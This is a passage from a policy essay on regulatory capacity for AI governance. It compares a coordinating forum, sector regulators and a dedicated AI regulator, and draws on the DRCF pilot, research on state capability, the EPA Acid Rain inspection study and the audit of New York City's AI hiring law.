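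The DRCF costs little to run. Its members split the budget equally, and the privacy regulator's share for 2022–23 was £81,754, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. That puts the total for the four members at about £327,000, excluding staff on loan, of whom the privacy regulator alone supplied three. By early 2025 the forum had a core team of 16. The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) lists surveys of 750 organisations that build or use generative AI and of 4,000 consumers, training sessions with more than 1,000 attendances, and quarterly meetings with 13 other regulators. The forum estimates that doing its AI research jointly saved each member about £200,000. Since that report, it has published papers on AI agents and on how businesses adopt AI, and its members have tested shared ways of evaluating generative AI for use in their own supervision, as MLex (2026) reported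 in June. For 2026/27 it plans a Research Lab to coordinate the members' research (DRCF, 2026).

These savings on research and training are real, but joint casework went less smoothly. From April 2024 the forum ran a year-long pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, which gave free informal advice to companies whose products fell under at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives the results. Of 30 applicants, nine got full answers and eleven got partial help. Accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, against a target of eight weeks. The pilot cost £1,269,248 including preparation, or about £63,000 for each organisation it helped. The £10 million that the government had set aside for all its regulators would have paid for about eight such pilots.

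One regulator led the drafting of each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it. This caused delays because they differed over how much risk to accept and had different procedures for signing off. Other delays arose because some applicants asked vague questions or were hard to schedule, and some of the regulators' own guidance was unfinished. An independent evaluation judged the joint working a success and recommended continuing the service on a slightly larger scale. But the advice was not binding, and if four agencies need five months to agree on it, they would probably struggle to agree on a fine.

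The forum's services also mostly help companies. In September 2025 the government gave it £800,000 for a "one-stop-shop" library of digital rules, and DRCF (2025) describes the library's users as innovators. Someone refused a loan still has to work out which regulator to complain to, while companies get one place to ask about the rules.

In an early submission to the government, the forum suggested writing cooperation into the law on digital services and supporting information sharing between regulators (IAPP's *DRCF submits response on the future of the digital regulatory landscape*).

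British competition law has a stronger form of coordination. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and several sector regulators can all enforce the law, and they normally agree among themselves who takes a case. If they can't agree, regulations let the CMA decide, and it can take over a case that another regulator has started. This gives the other regulators good reason to settle early. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* describes regular dialogue and cooperation, for instance over which payments investigations to put first. An AI coordinator could have the same power to settle disagreements over cases without having any inspectors of its own.

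### Objections and replies

Some harms fall between sectors, as when a bank, a letting agency and a recruiter all use the same faulty software. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the human rights committee that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", with big gaps in coverage, according to Computer Weekly. Supporters of sector regulators reply that a legislature can fill a known gap more easily by extending one agency's remit than by founding a new agency. A regulator can also reach some suppliers through their customers. British and EU rules already require banks to give supervisors inspection rights in their contracts for important outsourced services. This works for suppliers that need banks as customers, but it doesn't cover letting agencies if nobody supervises them.

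Better-funded regulators tend to have more expertise. The Financial Conduct Authority's budget was more than £700 million in 2024/25, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law against discriminatory algorithms, had about £17 million. The commission isn't a member of the DRCF, though it joins in some of the forum's AI work. A pool of experts would help the commission only if it had enough lawyers and investigators to take a case forward after the experts had finished.

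Other agencies have the skill to regulate AI but little wish to use it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement against practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, although the statutes did not change. Many cases about algorithms would have to be brought on those grounds. In Britain, a planned bill would strengthen some regulators' duty to consider economic growth and let ministers give them strategic directions, according to Osborne Clarke. Supporters of existing agencies answer that a dedicated AI regulator would have received the same orders. That is right about pressure from the top of government, but less convincing about an agency that neglects AI because it has always had other priorities, since staff hired to work on AI would at least start with an interest in it. Competition law offers a remedy here too, because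 ministers can take competition powers away from a British sector regulator that uses them poorly.

Finally, other agencies may ignore a coordinator. Their heads answer to their own boards, ministers and statutes, and an agency that lends a good investigator to a joint project closes fewer of its own cases. Ireland's AI office and the forum that South Africa has proposed will both face this problem. Requiring agencies to answer the coordinator's referrals in writing by a fixed date would make neglect visible. Giving the coordinator control of some money would probably work better. If it pays for the experts, an agency that wants one has a reason to cooperate.

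### Facts to check in a particular country

The case for using existing regulators depends on whether they do their present jobs. A government can check by asking the banking supervisor how many lenders it inspected last year, and whether it has ever restricted or withdrawn a licence because of how a lender treated its customers. If the answers are "hardly any" and "never", the supervisor lacks the knowledge and leverage in practice, and adding AI to its duties won't change that.

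The case for using existing regulators also assumes that existing law covers most of the harm from AI. To check this, officials could have lawyers review 100 complaints about automated decisions and count those that no agency could currently pursue. A high count would call for new law, though not necessarily a new regulator.

A supervisor could test whether inspectors can learn enough about AI by training ten examiners, sending them to lenders whose scoring systems have already been studied by specialists, and counting how many of the known faults they find. A coordinator also needs a trial that measures how many referrals it sends out in a year and how many of them the agencies open.

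## The case for building capacity before creating new bodies

A government might run those checks and find that its banking supervisor has never examined a scoring system, its consumer agency investigates one complaint in ten, and nobody has budgeted for a specialist. Some researchers think such a government gains little by debating whether to have one AI regulator or several, because either design divides up the same investigators, lawyers and engineers without adding any.

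Suppose the state with six regulators can afford two AI specialists instead of 12. A single AI regulator that employed both would still lack most of the skills it needs. If each specialist joined a different sector regulator, the other four would have none. If a coordinating body lent both specialists to regulators, it would have no one left to do the coordinating.

Evidence from rich countries gives this view some support. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017), in *Building State Capability*, point out that rich countries resemble one another more in what their governments achieve than in how they organise them. The Dutch state, for example, pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running the schools through a large ministry, and its pupils do about as well as any. Design still matters in some cases. Irish law delays the collection of privacy fines however many lawyers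 the regulator hires, although a country faces this problem only after its regulator has carried out an investigation.

### Copying the form

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry", which they took from the sociology of organisations, for copying the form of a working institution without its ability to do the work. They think it makes sense for the people who do it, because a public body needs approval to get money and staff, and it can earn that approval either by producing results or by looking like bodies elsewhere that do. A regulator doesn't lose customers to competitors when it performs badly, and its results are hard to measure, so ministers and donors tend to judge it by money spent, staff trained and rules issued. Its managers then put their effort into those things, and its inspectors have little reason to take on difficult cases.

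After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, foreign donors paid for a modern courthouse. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) reports that the courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. The paper's example from India is more telling because researchers measured teacher absence before and after a reform. A 1996 survey of rural schools found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that raised budgets, improved buildings, and hired and trained teachers. More children enrolled, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48%.

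An AI regulator could similarly report a strategy, a public register and 200 trained officials without ever having examined a lender's scoring system. This is easier when officials define the problem as the lack of a favoured solution, a practice Andrews and colleagues describe. Creating an AI regulator solves the problem if officials define it as not having one, but if they define it as banks unlawfully refusing 1,000 applicants a year, the regulator has to reduce that number.

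Mimicry is hard to diagnose in a new agency. One that has an office and a logo but no cases after a year may be a mimic, or it may just need more time. Ofcom, which is not a mimic, needed well over a year before it could enforce Britain's online safety law.

### Too much, too soon

Countries that copy an institution from elsewhere usually copy its workload too. Pritchett and colleagues use the term "premature load bearing" for giving a young organisation tasks that would strain an experienced one. Some tasks go undone, and officials who are too few to apply a rule to everyone start deciding case by case whom to excuse. Companies learn to ask for exceptions, honest officials stop insisting on the rule, and the habit continues after the staff shortage has ended.

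In customs records from Kenya and Pakistan, the share of a product's value that customs collected rose with the official tariff until the tariff reached about 60%. Higher tariffs beyond that point did not raise the share, because importers had more to gain from evasion and officials had more to gain from helping them.

Better evidence comes from building permits. The World Bank used to estimate how long a firm would need to get one if it followed the law, and separately asked firms how long they had waited. Across 63 countries, firms waited an average of 58 days where the law implied fewer than 200, and 47 days where it implied more than 300. Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, gives Sudan as an extreme case. Following the law there would have taken 270 days in 2014, but 101 of 108 firms got their permits in under 15 days, and the median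 firm waited five. He reports that among states scoring below 4 out of 10 on capability, stricter rules are associated with less compliance. *Doing business in a deals world*, the peer-reviewed version of this work, reports the same result for low-capability states.

This is a correlation, and it may partly run the other way, since officials who sell exemptions have good reason to write strict rules. Building permits are also a special case because the firm has to apply to the state. The closest parallel in AI is licensing, or a duty to submit an impact assessment (a company's written account of the harm its system might do) for approval. The evidence applies much less to an agency that investigates complaints, because it can take a few cases and handle them properly.

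Pritchett also explains why countries find it hard to weaken or repeal a law they can't apply. Each firm finds it easier to arrange its own exception than to lobby for a better law. The campaigners who won the strict law don't want it weakened. Politicians like being able to enforce it against their enemies and waive it for their friends.

### The airport without roads

Shoumya Chowdhury and Anmita Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, make a similar argument about AI in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026). They compare the new AI policies to a five-star airport that no road reaches. Their main example is Bangladesh, whose draft policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. In their experience, new bodies there start with officials on loan from other ministries, most of whom know nothing about machine learning.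 They also cite the AGILE Index 2025, which covers 40 countries and in which middle-income countries score more than 40 percentage points below high-income ones on the ability to implement AI rules.

Advocates of building capacity first argue that an unenforced framework is "not a neutral document", because it leads citizens to believe they are protected and investors to believe that a working regulator exists. A borrower who believes that someone checks lenders' software may choose a lender less carefully. A foreign firm may base its plans on rules that officials will apply unpredictably or not at all. The law also makes the government look prepared, which weakens the pressure to do more.

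Chowdhury and Das offer no evidence of how often people rely on such laws, and one of their own points counts against the claim about citizens. They say the people most exposed, such as rural women, informal workers and speakers of languages that AI handles badly, are the least likely to invoke the protections. People who have never heard of a law can't be misled by it. The claim about governments seems stronger, because a minister who has launched a policy can honestly tell parliament that the country has one.

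They want four things in place first:

- government databases that can exchange data
- one well-funded regulator with real authority
- training for civil servants before the state deploys AI
- a focus on two or three sectors instead of the whole economy

One of Chowdhury and Das's four conditions is a regulator, so they do not favour leaving AI to existing agencies. They object to creating many bodies, and to creating them before there is money and staff to run them. Their other conditions are not equally urgent. Connected databases would help officials oversee the state's own use of AI, for example in welfare payments, but a banking supervisor can demand a lender's records without them, and joining up a government's databases can take many years. Training costs less, but Andrews and colleagues count it among the responses to failure that sound sensible and often change little. An official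 who returns from a course to an overloaded office still has too many files to get through.

*Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a case study of Nigeria based on interviews, quotes one person as saying, "You cannot regulate what you do not understand." But the study attributes the failure to enforce existing provisions to a lack of political will as well as of skills and resources. Neither money nor training would solve a lack of will. Where a government would rather not regulate, a policy of building capacity first gives it a comfortable way to avoid doing so.

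### Who writes the copied laws

Governments usually have reasons to copy institutions. A donor has to show results within the life of a grant, and a published strategy counts as a result while an investigation that might succeed in year six doesn't. Consultants work mostly with a small group of senior officials who speak their language, and seldom with the inspectors who will have to apply the rules. Andrews and colleagues describe how South Sudan issued a 413-page development plan one month after independence, with "zero tolerance" for corruption among its objectives, and how countries such as Liberia and Afghanistan earned new loans and progress towards debt relief by passing model procurement laws, whether or not officials followed them.

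Countries have had similar outside help with their AI policies. Chowdhury and Das note that Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with UNESCO and with GIZ, Germany's development agency. Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* reports that Zimbabwe's 2026 strategy drew on UNESCO advice paid for by an American foundation, and that the strategy has no budget. At a workshop in Nairobi, officials from 12 African countries compared their constraints. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study that draws on the workshop, describes a common difficulty in turning adopted strategies into working governance.

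Companies were also involved in Nigeria's 2025 strategy. Its drafters described it as "guided" by a Google report that recommends putting all new government computing in the cloud first, a service that Google sells. Meta, Microsoft and Google helped create the strategy's workshop. Google also committed $2.1 million to support the strategy's implementation, according to Just Security. Chowdhury and Das cite Just Security but mistakenly say that the money was for the strategy's development. In Google's announcement of the money, *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, Balogun lists recipients that teach AI skills and online safety.

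A ministry with no one who has ever drafted a technology law has to get advice somewhere, and taking outside help doesn't prove that outsiders control the result. Outside influence also isn't limited to donors or poor countries. Pan African Review reports that lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led Brazil's government in 2025 to take content recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list in its AI bill. A donor or company that helps write a law doesn't have to staff the agency that enforces it, so it has little reason to keep the agency's workload small.

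### The cost of waiting

An obvious objection to building capacity first is that lenders, employers and police forces already use AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) says that "inaction should not be considered a neutral stance." Chowdhury and Das agree that countries should not wait, citing biased credit decisions, deepfakes and unauthorised facial recognition as present harms.

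Waiting for a strong state could also take centuries. Pritchett and colleagues calculated how fast each country's administration had improved since independence and how long it would need, at that pace, to match Singapore's. For the 15 weakest states, the average was 672 years. The calculation extends a straight line through subjective ratings, so it is not a forecast, but it does show that no one can plan for a date when capacity will exist.

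Agencies also learn by enforcing. Their staff find out which documents to demand from a lender, and which arguments a judge will accept, by bringing cases rather than just preparing for them. Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over its handling of users' data, with no AI statute and in a country where many laws go unenforced. Supporters of a new body add that a statute helps it get money. A finance minister can quietly cancel a project inside a ministry, but the director of an agency created by parliament can complain in public that it can't do its legal duty.

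A statute is a weak guarantee of funding, though. South Africa's Information Regulator has a statute and is still short of money, and Poland's AI commission lost much of its planned budget before it had a statute. The reviewers of Kenya's AI bill, whose report iAfrica covered, thought the bill's credibility would depend entirely on whether the commissioner had proper funding from the first day.

The point about learning is much harder to dismiss, and Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock largely accept it. They think organisations become capable by struggling with real problems, so they distrust training as a substitute. They object to how much organisations are asked to take on. But asking less of them also has drawbacks, as one of their own examples shows. In the First World War, General Pershing refused to put American soldiers under British and French command because he wanted to build a capable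 American army. He succeeded, but the British and French lost many more men while they waited. A slow start on regulating AI similarly harms applicants whom faulty software turns down in the meantime.

Starting with two or three sectors is a compromise between these positions. An agency with ten investigators could assign one to each of ten sectors or five to each of two, and a team of five can finish a case while one member is ill and another is in court. People in the other eight sectors get nothing new, although they keep their existing rights. The choice of sectors therefore matters a great deal. The Tony Blair Institute recommends using local research to rank the risks and directing resources to the worst. A government that considered only capacity would start with banks, which have the best supervisors, and might never reach the phone-based lenders that many poorer people use.

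### A plan in stages

The Tony Blair Institute sets out five steps: define objectives, agree on principles, choose a general approach, design the measures, and keep adapting. It suggests that countries with little capacity begin with principles and use existing laws while they prepare new ones. The steps give governments a sequence for drafting, but principles are the easiest part to copy, and a government could complete the first four steps without investigating anyone.

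A capability-based plan would instead make each new duty depend on how well the agency had performed the last one. The thresholds below and the choice of lending as the starting sector are illustrative.

| Stage | What officials do | What triggers the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Old law, one sector | A small team of specialists checks lenders' scoring systems under existing law | The team has examined 20 lenders, and at least half of those with faults have fixed them |
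| 2. Registration, second sector | Lenders register their systems, and the team starts on hiring or health | 90% of known lenders have registered, and the team decides most complaints within six months |
| 3. Wider powers | One regulator gets its own statute, budget and power to fine | The finance ministry has paid the full budget two years running, and courts uphold most decisions |
| 4. Approval before use | Companies need permission for a few dangerous uses | No further stage; officials review the list of uses each year |

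A government that followed Chowdhury and Das closely would create a single regulator at stage 1 and limit it to two or three sectors. A government that preferred to use existing agencies could put the first team in the central bank, and might stop after stage 2 if it found few harms that existing agencies could not pursue. In both cases licensing would come last, because the evidence on permits suggests that overloaded officials handle licensing badly.

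Officials who want to reach the next stage can cheat, for example by closing complaints without reading them. An outside auditor could reopen 50 closed files at random, or send lenders pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers. Donors could pay for results verified this way. Pritchett and colleagues discuss "Cash on Delivery" aid, under which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays once a third party has confirmed success. An AI regulator could be paid this way for each fault that a lender corrected, though this would tempt it to look for easy faults.

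Triggers also need deadlines, or a government that dislikes regulation can stay at stage 1 indefinitely by never hiring the team. The law could require the minister to report after two years on any threshold the agency had missed, and require parliament either to fund the missing posts or to drop the duty openly. It could also make expansion reversible. For example, if the share of complaints decided on time fell by half after the agency took on hospitals, the agency would have to hand back the hospital work until it had cleared the lending backlog.

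## Whether new duties weaken the enforcement of old ones

A rule that makes an agency hand back oversight of hospitals when its backlog of lending cases grows assumes that new duties take effort away from old ones. Invented figures can illustrate how large that loss might be, and how much of it comes from the new duty rather than from creating a second agency.

### An illustration with a budget of 100

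A hypothetical consumer agency has 100 to spend each year. Rent, managers and computer systems cost 20 however many cases it handles, which leaves 80 for casework. An ordinary case costs 2, so the agency handles 40 a year.

Parliament then makes the agency responsible for AI without giving it more money. An AI case costs 4 because someone has to test the software. If the agency divides its casework money equally between ordinary cases and AI cases, it handles 20 ordinary cases and 10 AI cases.

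If parliament instead splits the 100 equally between the old agency and a new AI body, each pays its own overhead of 20 and has 30 left. Ordinary cases fall to 15 a year. At 4 per case, the AI body handles 7.5 cases a year, fewer than the single agency did. It would handle more only if its specialists cut the cost of a case below 3. The unfunded duty reduced ordinary cases by 20 a year, and adding the second body reduced them by another 5.

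New money helps a great deal. Suppose the old agency keeps its budget of 100, drops AI and returns to 40 ordinary cases, while the AI body gets its own budget of 50 and handles 7.5 AI cases. If the old agency had received the extra 50 instead, it could have handled 40 ordinary cases and 12.5 AI cases, because it already had an office and managers. But that comparison matters only if the finance ministry would have given the old agency the money, and supporters of a new body doubt that it would.

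Finally, suppose every case needs a judgment and the only court can decide 25 a year, taking ordinary and AI cases in proportion to how many of each arrive.

| Arrangement | Ordinary cases | AI cases | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency with 100, before the AI duty | 40 | 0 | 25 ordinary |
| One agency with 100, after the AI duty | 20 | 10 | 17 ordinary, 8 AI |
| Two agencies sharing 100 | 15 | 7.5 | All 22.5 |
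| Old agency with 100, AI body with 50 | 40 | 7.5 | 21 ordinary, 4 AI |
| One agency with 150 | 40 | 12.5 | 19 ordinary, 6 AI |

Once the court is included, an extra 50 a year raises the number of judgments only from 22.5 to 25. The well-funded AI body also reduces ordinary judgments from 25 to 21, even though the old agency has lost no money or staff.

### How an overloaded agency chooses

The equal split of casework money was an assumption, and a real agency chooses what to neglect. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, a chapter of *Triage Bureaucracy*, describe several motives that might guide this choice. An agency that wants to do the most good takes the cases with the most harm at stake. One that wants to close as many files as possible takes the easy ones, and will neglect AI because an AI case costs twice as much as an ordinary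 one. Officials who worry about their legal duties may work through files in order of arrival, which favours older laws, while those who worry about ministers and newspapers will favour the newest law.

An unfunded AI duty can pull investigators away from old work, or it can go unenforced while the old work carries on. Knill and colleagues measure the severity of this triage by how often an agency has to choose between tasks and how much it gives up each time. Triage can be as mild as answering a letter late or as severe as ending a whole class of inspections.

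### Acid rain and the other factories

The most careful measurement of how new duties affect the enforcement of old ones comes from air pollution regulation in the United States. In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write the rules, distribute tradable sulphur dioxide allowances, and monitor and enforce compliance. From 1995 the programme covered 263 combustion units at the largest and dirtiest plants, which added work for six of the EPA's ten regions. In 2000 it expanded to nearly all fossil-fuel power plants, which added work for the other four regions.

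Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, used this staggered start as a natural experiment. For 4,338 industrial sites that the EPA had inspected at least once between 1985 and 2005, they recorded whether it inspected each site in each year from 1990 to 2001, leaving out inspections made only for the Acid Rain Program. They then measured how the chance of an inspection changed after 1995 in the six regions and subtracted the change in the other four. A national budget cut, for example, would affect both groups and cancel out.

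This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed parallel paths without the programme. Their paths were nearly parallel before 1995. The six regions also had to do the new work without extra people, and personnel records show no significant difference between the two groups in how staff numbers changed.

The chance of an inspection at an unrelated plant fell modestly in the programme's first year and then steeply. By the third year, according to the working paper's text, it was about 22.6 "percent" lower in the six regions, relative to the others. The model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, so the figure is most naturally read as percentage points. If the EPA would otherwise have visited 50 plants in every 100, a fall of 22.6 percentage points would leave 27, while a fall of 22.6% would leave 39. Kaplaner and colleagues also describe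 the effect as one plant in five no longer getting its usual inspections, which fits percentage points.

They checked several innocent explanations:

- Power plants in the programme had to install instruments that report emissions continuously, which might have made some visits unnecessary. Leaving out sites that fell under several programmes, including this one, did not change the result.
- The EPA might have swapped visits for desk checks. It did slightly more checking of documents from its offices, but not nearly enough to make up for the visits it dropped.
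- State and local inspectors might have taken over. Their inspections did not rise in the six regions.

The gap between the groups disappeared once all ten regions had to run the programme. It began to close a year early, perhaps because the remaining regions were already preparing. Kaplaner and colleagues take this as confirmation, since every region now had to neglect some of its other work. But the method measures only the difference between the groups, and the gap would also have closed if the first six regions had learned to manage the new work and gone back to the other factories. A government would want to know whether the loss of enforcement was lasting or ended after a few years.

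The result is also less certain than the number of sites suggests. Kaplaner and colleagues calculated how far the groups would have had to drift apart for some other reason before the effect lost statistical significance. In the second year after the start, a drift as large as the biggest one before 1995 would be enough, and in the third it would have to be 1.7 times as large. They also calculated their margins of error as if each site were a separate case. The programme reached whole regions at once, and there are only ten regions, so the margins are probably too narrow. Because they counted inspections, they can't say whether the neglected factories polluted more.

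Even so, a fall of that size is hard to dismiss, and the Acid Rain Program was an easy duty compared with regulating AI. Later assessments found that its rules were mostly procedural and that the required controls were affordable. An agency that had to check scoring systems would also have to learn a new subject. But a dozen AI complaints a year would add little to a consumer agency's work.

The journal version, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), reports the same kind of fall in inspections and draws on 28 interviews with officials in Germany, Italy and Portugal, compared with 53 in the working paper. An Italian official in the working paper said that requests from the EU came first, then the ministry's, then the provinces', and everything else "when there is time". A manager at a German water authority said that checks on whether permit holders were still complying tended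 to fall short. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they make it unlikely that it happens only at the EPA.

### Why some agencies cope

Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in the book's *Conclusion*, report that the stock of environmental policies in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom grew by an average of 662% between 1976 and 2020. Social policies grew by 28.3%, while administrative resources in both fields stagnated at best. In two cross-country studies cited by Kaplaner and colleagues, Limberg and colleagues found that new policies improve results only when capacity grows with them, and Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues found that policies work less well as the gap between workload and capacity widens.

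Yet Knill and colleagues acknowledge that they see no widespread failure of government at the national level. Some agencies absorb new work and others hardly manage their old work. They explain the difference by three conditions:

- whether politicians can blame the agency when enforcement fails
- whether the agency can get more money and staff
- whether its own people are committed enough to make up for what is missing

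In *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, an earlier article on the same comparison, Zink (2024) describes the approach as exploratory. The conditions are an interpretation of cases the researchers had already studied, so they shouldn't be relied on to predict how a particular AI regulator will perform.

The condition about blame helps explain why governments keep adding duties without paying for them. A minister gets credit for an AI law on the day it passes, but voters seldom connect a faster investigation five years later with the minister who paid for the investigators. In a 2020 study of overloaded officials in India, which Knill and colleagues cite, Dasgupta and Kapur made the related argument that politicians have little reason to pay for staff when it is unclear which of them is responsible for carrying out a policy. India is the only one of these cases that resembles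 the countries with the weakest enforcement. The measured effects come from the United States and western Europe, where agencies had much more enforcement capacity to lose.

Denmark's environmental agency has formal procedures that require policymakers to assess whether a new rule is feasible before they adopt it, and new duties there rarely come without resources. In Italy and Portugal, ministries often pass work down without money or staff. A cruder remedy, which 18 democracies have adopted in some form, is to repeal one rule for each new one. Knill and colleagues doubt that it works, because no outside body punishes a ministry that ignores it. American agencies got around their version by combining several provisions into a single rule.

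### Two British regulators

Knill, Steinebach and Zink's *The United Kingdom* (2025) contrasts an agency that triages constantly with one that rarely has to. The Environment Agency, which polices pollution in England, was meant to be a single office for environmental matters, much like the single AI regulator that some governments want. It began work in 1996 as a merger of 85 organisations with different pay, habits and ideas about regulation. Four years later a parliamentary committee condemned its leadership. By the early 2000s it was working well, and staff remember that the big European water laws of that period came with funding.

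Governments then cut the Environment Agency's budget while its duties kept growing. Leaving the EU added more duties, including a British emissions trading scheme. Between 2018 and 2023, the agency's inspections of businesses licensed to take water from rivers and the ground fell from 4,539 to 2,303. Figures released in 2020 implied that it would inspect the average English farm once every 263 years. Under its "incident triage project", it stopped attending to pollution reports it judged minor. Officers objected that they usually couldn't judge how serious an incident was without visiting. People also had less reason to report pollution that nobody would investigate, so the triage weakened detection too.

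Funding fell while duties rose, so the case can't show how much harm the duties would have done by themselves. The same is true of the EPA in later years. In *Running on Fumes*, Mintz (2016) described historically low budgets and staffing and declining inspections at the agency, while its responsibilities had expanded significantly. The Acid Rain study is more useful here because staffing changed in the same way in both groups of regions.

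The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions, is the agency that copes. Its job is so narrow that ministers can hardly give it unrelated work. It controls some income from outside the government's budget, and its reputation attracts skilled staff. This is encouraging for supporters of a dedicated AI regulator, since a legislature could give a new body a similarly narrow remit and a levy on the companies it supervises. Knill and colleagues explain how such a body protects itself, but the agencies around it might still lose out. AI is also a much wider subject than pensions, so a body overseeing all its uses would be more like the Environment Agency.

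Independence from ministers can both weaken and protect an agency's enforcement. Knill and colleagues argue that politicians can more easily escape blame for a formally autonomous agency, so they have less reason to fund it. They also think the Environment Agency suffered because its founding law lets ministers guide its objectives, and they contrast it with Ireland's more independent environmental regulator. A government can't easily have the benefits of both arrangements. If it makes an AI regulator independent, a dedicated levy would protect the regulator better than a minister's goodwill would.

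A third British case shows that a workload can grow without any new law. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, has had almost no new policies to administer since the financial crisis, but reforms to existing benefits have overwhelmed it. For instance, requiring unemployed people to attend weekly meetings took up a great deal of caseworkers' time but did not count as a new policy. A data protection authority could face the same problem as software spreads. If lenders in its country replaced their loan officers with scoring systems, complaints about automated decisions might triple under an unchanged privacy law. Declining to pass an AI law therefore doesn't guarantee that enforcement of existing laws will stay as it is.

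### New York's hiring law

New York City gave an AI duty to an existing agency, and enforcement of the new duty suffered. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose people for promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool every year for differences between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which already policed shops and workplaces, has enforced the law since July 2023 and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

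In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". The figures here come from the law firm DLA Piper's account of the audit, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The staff also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

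The 17 were potential violations, and a proper investigation might not have confirmed them all. But if they were all real, the department missed at least 16 in documents that companies had already published. There were also more companies to check than those 32. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) found 116 public audits under the law by early November 2024, and a search for published audits can't find employers that use a tool but publish nothing.

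The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak because most of the test complaints were misrouted. Relying on complaints fits the idea of triage, but a shortage of money explains only part of what the auditors found. Clear instructions on a website cost little. The department also did not use its formal workbook for such investigations or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation on possible violations. A coordinating body depends on agencies asking for help, which this department did not do even within its own city government.

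The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to find out why it received so few complaints, to set up ways to look for unreported breaches, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals let it keep control of part of its workload.

Since then the department has gained money, staff and a research division under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, lists hiring tools among the things they should check. But the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has given early attention to pricing and to subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The city has banned prices based on personal data, and rules on hidden fees and AI chatbots are on the way. Enforcement of the hiring law will compete with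 all of this work for the new investigators' time.

The audit shows that a rich city with an established agency can leave an AI law largely unenforced for two years. A country with fewer investigators would probably have at least as much difficulty enforcing one. The Comptroller examined only the hiring law, so the audit doesn't show whether the department's older work on shops and wages also suffered.

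### How a separate body could dilute enforcement

In all these cases an existing agency took on the new work. The EPA's regions dropped visits to other factories because the same staff had to deal with acid rain. An AI regulator with its own staff would not directly pull examiners away from banks, so the Acid Rain figure does not predict its effect on older agencies. The evidence applies more directly to giving AI to an agency that is already overloaded. Anyone who opposes a new regulator because existing agencies are overloaded has to explain why those agencies could take on AI too.

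A separate AI regulator could still weaken older agencies by taking part of their budget, hiring away their staff, filling the courts with its cases or drawing political attention away from them.

A new AI regulator competes with older agencies for public money, and how much this matters depends on which budget funds it. A body half the size of South Africa's Information Regulator would cost about R70 million a year. The national treasury could easily find that, but if the justice department had to take it from what it now gives the Information Regulator, that regulator would lose half its income. The government cut the Environment Agency's budget while adding to its duties, but it did so because of general austerity, with no rival agency involved. The new body can also lose money, as Poland's planned AI commission did before it existed. It is therefore very plausible that a new regulator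 would reduce older agencies' budgets, but these cases don't measure the effect. Comparing those agencies' budgets, adjusted for inflation, before and after the new body opens would measure it.

A new AI regulator can weaken older agencies by hiring their specialists. If a data protection authority has ten investigators and the only two who understand scoring systems leave for the AI regulator, it loses 20% of its investigators and perhaps all of its cases against lenders. The best evidence of this problem is testimony, such as Chowdhury and Das's account of new Bangladeshi bodies that start with borrowed staff. Poland's ministry also worried about competition for specialists, but used it as an argument for having one AI body. Older agencies may lose staff time even if nobody resigns, because they have to sit on the new body's board and answer its requests. Shared work can also be slow. Britain's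 joint advice service for AI companies, for example, had delays.

A new body can avoid some of this by recruiting outside government. If it pays better than the civil service, it may even bring back people who had left for private companies. Most governments could check personnel records themselves to see where its first 50 employees had worked before.

Ireland's unpaid fines are good evidence that courts can hold up enforcement. The claim that AI cases would push out other cases is supported only by the arithmetic for a hypothetical court with 25 places. The effect would be strongest in a country where one administrative court hears appeals from every regulator, and weak in the first years, when an AI regulator has few cases. It is not an argument against a new body in particular, because any arrangement that brings more cases to the same judges has this effect, including a well-funded unit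 inside the central bank.

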